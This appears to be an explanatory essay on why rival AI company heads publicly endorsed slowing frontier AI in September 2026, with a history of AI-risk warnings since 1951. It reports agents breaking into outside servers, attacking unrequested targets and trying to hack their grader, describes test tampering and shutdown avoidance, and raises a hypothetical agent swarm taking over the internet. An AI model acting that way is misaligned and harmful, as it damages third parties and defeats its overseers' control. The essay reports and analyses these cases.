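# Why rival AI leaders publicly warn about AI risk

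## Rival AI leaders and the worry they share

On Saturday 12 September 2026, leading figures from four competing AI companies agreed publicly that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. At ten in the morning, New York time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quoted the essay and added, "Dario is right." At half past twelve Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward". The four statements, from companies that rarely agree, came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz,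 2026).

All four men had warned about AI before, and people have long argued over their motives. Some think the warnings are sincere, while others suspect the men are trying to sell their products or get laws their companies would like.

The endorsements varied in strength. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Hassabis approved of the direction but said the details still needed work. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* noted that he also tied the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Musk gave no reasons for his endorsement. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that he signed the March 2023 open letter asking for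 a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei now calls for a slowdown, but he wrote in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.

The behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, had changed over the summer. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) described the main cases. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests, and in early August Meta reported a similar case. By Amodei's account, the agents in the OpenAI case attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody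 was hurt and the economic damage was small. Some observers also pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Amodei's argument depends both on how models behave now and on how much harm a later model would do. The incidents are good evidence that present models will sometimes act well outside their instructions, but much weaker evidence about that later harm.

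### The four leaders and their companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. He worked at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Altman runs OpenAI, whose chatbot, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022 and introduced most of the public to this kind of AI.

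Musk, who also heads the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015 and left in 2018. In 2023 he set up xAI, which makes the Grok models. It is now part of SpaceX and is named SpaceXAI, though much of the press still calls it xAI. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2024. In August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and handed day-to-day operations, including the Gemini models, to Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

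The companies are rivals for customers and researchers, but money also passes between them. Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, according to IBTimes Australia's report on his endorsement, *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Bonk (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Musk and Google therefore both have a financial stake in Anthropic's success.

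### The terms they use

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Pacing the frontier" means slowing the improvement of these models. Amodei said explicitly that it does not mean ending training.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Amodei often writes about a lower threshold, "powerful AI", which his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. Much of the disagreement over when such AI will arrive comes from people using different thresholds.

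An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This does not require malice or anything like consciousness. For example, a model rewarded in training for high test scores may tamper with the test if that raises its score.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. Amodei believes the early stages began around the summer of 2026, and he gave this and the Hugging Face attack as his two reasons for changing his mind. The worry is that if each generation of models shortens the work on the next, people will have less and less time to check them.

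An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The definition therefore covers a future in which everyone survives but nobody can change course any more.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot undo the publication, and users can remove the safeguards.

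### What they disagree about

The companies differ more in their practices on open release than in their stated principles. In March 2024 Musk's xAI published the parameters of its model Grok-1, less than three weeks after he had sued OpenAI, partly for keeping its technology closed. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 but keeps its strongest models closed. Google similarly offers the open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models. Anthropic has kept its Claude models closed.

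The clearest contrast on binding law came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei and Altman published plans a few hours apart. Amodei asked for federal legislation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers adopt shared standards, including limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* attributed the difference to who decides. Under Amodei's plan, public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. OpenAI's plan would have the companies agree on the limits among themselves and gives government no specific role. Altman did welcome a federal framework in September, but he saw no need to wait for one.

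Military work led to an open break in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department cut ties with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which Altman said had similar limits. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both accept selling AI to the armed forces. The dispute was over whether a supplier may set conditions its customer does not want, and what to do when the customer refuses them.

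Amodei is most hawkish on China. He argued in September that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. In his November essay he called for cooperating with China on safety but supported keeping export controls, which restrict the sale to China of the advanced chips used to train frontier models. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that such controls would not work, because China would find ways around them or build its own factories. If the controls fail, the American lead shrinks, and by Amodei's reasoning so does the time companies could gain by slowing down.

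On the day he endorsed Amodei's essay, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq less than ten weeks later, on 19 November, and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) called the largest offering in history. Either Anthropic has taken on shareholder pressures that make safety work harder, or Altman's reason for the delay looks less convincing.

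The table sets the four leaders' positions side by side on the issues where each of them, or his company, has taken one.

| Leader | Publishing model parameters | Who should check frontier models | Military work | Form of company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | No Claude model | Public agencies or licensed testers, under federal law | Refused two uses, February 2026 | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 |
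| Altman (OpenAI) | Two models in August 2025, flagships closed | Companies under shared standards, with independent auditors | Agreed to classified work, February 2026 | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation, unlisted |
| Musk (xAI) | Grok-1 in March 2024 | Rival companies, before release | Pentagon contract, July 2025 | Part of SpaceX |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Gemma family, Gemini closed | An industry-wide standards body, before release | Google dropped its pledge against AI weapons, February 2025 | Division of Alphabet, a listed company |

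(A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.)

Personal distrust is the last problem and possibly the worst. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in February 2024, accusing them of abandoning the non-profit purpose he had donated to support. He withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. Amodei founded Anthropic with people who had left OpenAI. Such distrust hinders any agreement to slow down, because each company has to believe that the others are keeping to it. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

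### Different dangers behind one warning

The dangers that the leaders named in their September statements overlap only in part, although newspapers reported the statements as a common alarm. Amodei's essay listed loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Two days later, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), Altman said AI could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of the future to it, a danger also on Amodei's list, or power could become too concentrated, which was not.

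Even there the two men describe different things. Amodei's example is a swarm of misaligned agents that, six to twelve months on, might take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from such a catastrophe, so it falls short of an existential risk as defined above, though Amodei expects the possible damage to grow as models improve. Altman was talking about the future as a whole. In November he and Brockman went further and argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its intelligence got too far ahead of human understanding. Better alignment research would deal with Amodei's swarm but not with this superintelligence, so Altman and Brockman want a movable ceiling on capability as well as safeguards. Altman conceded that asking for such a ceiling was not a natural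 position for him.

Misuse is a danger even without misalignment, because a system can do what a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state asks. Hassabis gave misuse a prominent place in a July 2026 essay. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that he warned of growing cyber, biological and nuclear risks, and of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. Of these dangers, misuse also has the most ordinary kind of evidence, which is reports of actual incidents. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very probably from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies.

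Altman and Amodei both worry about concentration of power, but in different forms. Altman fears that a single person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, citing "one lab ending up with too much power" as an example. In the September essay, Amodei wrote about authoritarian states getting the technology. Altman's version could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, while Amodei's applies to neither. Each man's account leaves his own company in a tolerable position, though that doesn't make either account false.

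Job loss differs from the other risks because it could happen if AI systems simply do people's work well and cheaply, without any malfunction or malicious use. It could cause great hardship without threatening human survival or control. Amodei includes it under economic disruption, but Altman did not count it among his two risks.

These distinctions matter because the remedies conflict. Publishing a model's parameters spreads power more widely but also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. A law that allowed only a few closely supervised companies to train frontier models would make loss of control less likely but concentrate power in those companies. Slowing down in the United States alone gives safety researchers time, but Amodei thinks that past a certain point it also gives China the lead. Two people who both say that AI could end in disaster may therefore want opposite laws.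 It is unclear which of Amodei's dangers Musk had in mind when he said "Dario is right", or whether he meant all of them.

### What needs explaining

Company heads do not normally tell the public that their product might cause a catastrophe. Investors seem not to have been frightened off when AI leaders did so, though one would expect them to be. Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion two months after its chief executive had written that a swarm of agents might soon be able to seize the internet. Either the warnings harm the companies less than one would think, or investors discount them, or the warnings help the companies somewhat.

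Competitors who agree on little else agree on this, perhaps because they have all seen the same evidence. Their employees have seen it too. In July 2026, two months before the essay, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. Berkowitz's less flattering explanation was that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, people would know the whole thing had been a bid for favourable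 rules.

Despite their warnings, these leaders keep building AI. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great. Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, though they also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Less than four weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continued.

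## Public warnings from 1951 to mid-2026

The worry that Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis voiced in September 2026 is about as old as the electronic computer. For most of its history, the people who raised it publicly were academics with no AI product to sell.

### Three scientists, 1951 to 1965

Alan Turing worked out the theory of the programmable computer in the 1930s, and by 1951 he was working with one of the first such machines at the University of Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that people could build thinking machines and that the machines, once built, would soon outstrip them. Machines would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another broadcast that year he called the prospect remote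 but "not astronomically remote", and according to *Mocking AI Panic* he expected it within the next thousand years if it came at all. Turing did not call for any action. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how control might fail. He began with checkers programs that learned from their past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had written them. The programmers no longer had full control of what they had made. Wiener worried that a machine that acts faster than people can follow may do its damage before they understand it, and that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also worried that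 a machine would follow its instructions too literally. If an army trained a machine on war games whose scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine could sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. This problem is now called misalignment. Wiener asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead, and to give up "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" with new powers, the better.

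I. J. Good had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War and held research posts at Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The same idea is behind recursive self-improvement and, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the later term "technological singularity".

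Good wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and that proviso was his only warning. He later changed his mind. James Barrat reported in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in an autobiographical note of 1998, suspected that "survival" in that opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from keeping control.

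None of the three men ran a company or used these remarks to raise investment, so people can arrive at the idea without a commercial motive. Executives who later repeated it may still have had other reasons for doing so.

### An executive, a start-up founder and a bestseller, 2000 to 2014

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was probably the first prominent technology executive to warn publicly about AI. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as intelligent robots. All three could produce things that copy themselves and, unlike nuclear weapons, none needed rare materials or large plants, so a small group might do enormous harm. He asked for "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies under a system of inspection modelled on arms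 control. This went further than anything the four leaders have asked for since. Sun sold servers and workstations rather than AI, though Joy admitted that his own software might help others build the machines that replaced humanity.

The first warning from a founder of one of today's leading AI companies drew far less attention. In June 2011 Shane Legg, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman the year before, answered written questions from Alexander Kruel for the internet forum LessWrong. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered virus. He gave even odds that somebody would build human-level AI by 2028. He said the chance of human extinction within a year or so of that might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He thought too few people were aware of the danger, but that wider awareness could backfire if large companies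 and governments secretly panicked and started an arms race.

Legg had a founder's stake in a small, secretive company that was trying to build what he described. LessWrong was an unlikely place to seek publicity, since few people outside a circle of enthusiasts read it. But that circle included some of DeepMind's first investors, among them Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, so posts there could reach people with money to invest. In 2012 Tallinn joined a philosopher and an astronomer in proposing a research centre at Cambridge, now the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), to study what CSER called "extinction-level" risks from biotechnology and AI.

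The subject reached the general public in 2014. That spring Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the *Huffington Post* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gave the argument its standard form. Bostrom argued that intelligence doesn't determine aims, so a very capable system could have almost any aim. Almost any aim would also give the system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that aim. A system with a harmless-sounding aim could therefore displace people, and the first superintelligence might become too powerful to correct. Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how to control such a system before anyone built one. He directed an institute funded by grants for studying risks of this kind, so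 he benefited somewhat from public concern, though not on the scale of a technology fortune.

Musk read the book and wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At MIT in October he called it "our biggest existential threat", compared building it to summoning a demon, and said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He had no AI company of his own then, as people who defend his sincerity often point out, but he had invested in two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Vicarious. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the field, not for the return.

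### Research, principles and a promise, 2015 to 2018

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, brought academics and people from industry together in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to an open letter, whose signatories included Hawking, Musk, Hassabis and Legg. It asked for research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and mentioned avoiding "potential pitfalls" without naming extinction. Musk gave $10 million for this research. The request suited nearly everyone who signed, because it would support researchers' work without slowing companies down. That July many of the same people, including Musk and Hassabis, signed a letter asking for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, which none of their companies sold.

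Altman was much blunter. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes these words as evidence that company leaders share the fear. In a second post, Altman asked governments to regulate the development of such intelligence, for example by requiring a person to approve each step of software's self-improvement past a certain point. He also hoped regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. That December he co-founded and began running OpenAI, which presented itself as one of the good guys. Altman had thanked Amodei, who was not yet at OpenAI, for reading drafts of the posts.

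At a second Future of Life Institute meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the list. Under the principles, among other things, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems able to improve themselves recursively should be under strict controls. The list covered most of what the leaders would be saying nine years later, but nobody was required to follow it.

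In July 2017 Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Altman, told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He wanted a government agency to study the field before regulating it. The same month Amodei, then on OpenAI's safety team, said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety to be first. He hoped the organisations involved could learn to cooperate as their number grew.

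OpenAI responded to that fear with a promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. The company worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If another project that was careful and shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI could promise to give up the race because it was still a non-profit, though it would decide for itself which rivals were careful enough. It set up a profit-making arm the following year.

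### The pause letter of March 2023

For the next few years, the companies built larger models and the warnings attracted little attention. They attracted more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released the more powerful GPT-4, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

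Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could enforce. The signatories warned of propaganda, job losses and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and asked whether anyone should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care equal to its importance, and complained that nobody was doing so.

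Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter came out, and by 5 May the number had reached 27,565. The best known were academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few DeepMind researchers also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The list was unreliable at first because people had shared the letter before its official release and others had added false names. Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged this two days after Fortune's report, and *The Verge* had already noted that Altman's was one of the joke signatures.

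Three company heads in the field did sign. Musk signed as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, but he had registered a new company, X.AI, in Nevada that month. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, known for image generation, and Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. None of them had a language model near the level of GPT-4. A six-month halt above that level would have held back OpenAI and perhaps Google and Anthropic, while a company starting from nothing could have used the time to catch up. This doesn't show that Musk signed for that reason, since he had been saying similar things for nine years, but he gave up much less by signing than Altman would have.

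### Hinton's departure and the sentence on extinction

On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, where he had worked for a decade. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind all of today's leading models. He was 75, an age when many people have already retired, and said he had given up his senior post so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on his employer. He also said that Google had acted responsibly. He had once expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He feared false images and text in the near term, and systems that acted on their own aims in the longer term. He had not signed the March letter, but he thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether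 they could control it.

Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement with his name listed first. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, as did Bengio, Russell and executives of Microsoft. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Musk was not among the notable signatories the center announced.

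The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* named a worse outcome than most of the March letter did, but asked for almost nothing. It explains that people found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, and that a very short text might help. It was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that each person holds an opinion, knows that the others hold it, and knows that they know he does. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet as long as he thinks he is alone. The Los Angeles Times (2023) compared the two documents and asked in its article's web address whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The leaders have faced that suspicion ever since.

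### Why company heads signed one and not the other

People could sign both the March letter and the May statement, as Bengio and Russell did, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the statement. The simplest explanation is that the letter would have required them to stop their most important work within weeks and trust their competitors to do the same, while the statement let them carry on as before.

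The March letter was also partly an attack on the AI laboratories. Its signatories described them as locked in an "out-of-control race" and wrote that decisions about developing advanced AI must not be left to unelected technology leaders. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." Altman could hardly have signed without conceding that the time for those measures had come.

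At an MIT event in April 2023, Altman said that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a pause would have disrupted OpenAI less than it seemed, which makes his refusal harder to explain by immediate self-interest alone. Amodei later said that the models of 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to be much use. That is at least consistent with signing a statement about the future while refusing a pause at the time, but he gave this explanation three years afterwards.

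The company heads had already voiced this fear in public. Footnotes to the March letter cite an interview in which Altman said he was a little bit scared of AI, and another in which Hassabis urged caution. Altman had also asked the US Senate for a licensing system two weeks before the May statement. The May 2023 signatures are therefore little evidence of how much the leaders would give up, but they made it respectable for a company head to use the word "extinction".

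### A quieter two years, 2024 and 2025

The leaders put more effort into describing AI's benefits, though they did not withdraw their warnings. At Davos in January 2024 Altman said that human-level AI would "change the world much less than we all think". In October Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. He explained in it that he still thought the risks mattered most, but that people also needed something to hope for. Altman titled his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. When Musk launched a new Grok model that July, he said he thought AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

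The political climate had also become less receptive to safety warnings. The international summit series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit was called the AI Action Summit when it met in Paris in February 2025. There the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Companies that wanted contracts and permits from his government had less reason to talk about extinction. Amodei was a partial exception. He called the Paris meeting a missed opportunity, and in May he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Scher and colleagues also cite his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.

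Employees and outsiders also became more direct. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of dangers as severe as human extinction and asked companies to stop punishing staff who raised concerns. Several signed anonymously, and the former employees risked losing shares in a company whose exit agreements had forbidden criticism of it.

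In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, along with tens of thousands of others, including people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans agreed with the proposal and 5% favoured the status quo. No head of a leading AI company signed. The institute's earlier pause letter would have delayed their plans by six months, but the prohibition would have stopped them from developing superintelligence, which several of them had announced as their goal.

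### The employees' letter of July 2026

Amodei wrote about the dangers again, at length, in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and other groups began to speak up. After Anthropic's break with the Defense Department in February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against letting the government play the companies off against one another. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their aim as "shared understanding and solidarity". On 13 July more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned of an economic upheaval that might be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that they wanted governments and businesses to prepare at once.

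After the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society had time to adapt. His position at Davos had been very different. He made the podcast remark nearly two months before he endorsed Amodei's essay.

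On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The launch-day copy lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) reported that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. The signatories feared that recursive self-improvement would outpace human control. They asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

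The signatories were a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, cites Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Those counts include salespeople and office staff, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei and several of his co-founders. Musk's xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, so most signatories ran little risk by agreeing with it in public, though some of the 267 who stayed anonymous evidently saw a risk.

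Anthropic's role deserves some suspicion. In June it had published research on recursive self-improvement arguing that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and the July letter repeats this point in nearly the same words. Nearly half of the first signatories worked at Anthropic. But 330 people at its closest rival also signed, and some went well beyond Anthropic's position. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the start-up Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish common knowledge, which was also the purpose of the one-sentence statement three years earlier.

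Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting work on superintelligence, thought the letter far too soft. The signatories had opened by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares replied that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commute. thezvi agreed that the wording played down the danger but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. That seems to be how such letters work. Unlike the 2023 statement, which warned of extinction but made no concrete request, the 2026 letter contained a more concrete request and never mentioned extinction.

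### From outsiders to executives

The table compares the main joint statements by what their signatories wanted and which company heads joined them.

| Date | Statement | Request | Heads of leading AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico letter | More research on safe and beneficial AI | Hassabis |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | Voluntary principles, including cooperation on safety | Altman, Hassabis, Musk |
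| March 2023 | Pause letter | Six-month halt above the level of GPT-4 | Musk, who was just starting xAI |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Global priority, no specific measure | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Prohibition until safe and publicly supported | None |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for a possible later slowdown | Amodei |

Over seventy-five years, the warnings came first from scientists outside the industry and later also from the executives who led it. Altman and Musk both warned about AI before they founded AI companies. The requests changed too, from research in 2015 to a slowdown in 2023 and the means of arranging one in 2026, though Joy had wanted to give up whole fields of research in 2000 and Altman had wanted regulation in 2015. The timescales in the warnings also shortened. Turing spoke of a thousand years and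 Legg of 2028, and by July 2026 Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI signatory, had written that many experts thought an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

Until the summer of 2026, the heads of the largest companies readily signed statements that required little of them but mostly didn't sign those that would have stopped their work. That September, they broke with this pattern by endorsing a slower pace, though they did so by endorsing a competitor's essay and had not yet agreed with one another on how much to slow down.

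## The view that the leaders believe what they say

The simplest explanation for the September 2026 endorsements is that the four leaders think AI could end in catastrophe. Even some critics of the industry accept that the fear is sincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thought many of these views were "very genuinely held", though he also saw commercial motives. Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the people inside the companies who warn about AI "do believe what they are saying", but that this was no reason for anyone else to believe it.

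Karpf was writing about two researchers at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in the second week of September, after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. In a post that drew more than 150 million views, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He also wrote that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who choose their words to sound sensible in the press admit privately that they are afraid. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Coxon is a better witness than most because he had worked at two of the companies and was leaving, but he did not name the executives.

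### Scott Alexander's three arguments

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest recent case for the leaders' sincerity on 15 October 2026. He has warned about AI for years and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI may kill everyone, so he is not neutral. He was responding to people who think the companies talk about extinction to advertise their products' power, to distract from present harms such as plagiarism, or to get governments to shut out smaller rivals, and he called all these explanations clearly false. He argued that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that such corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb".

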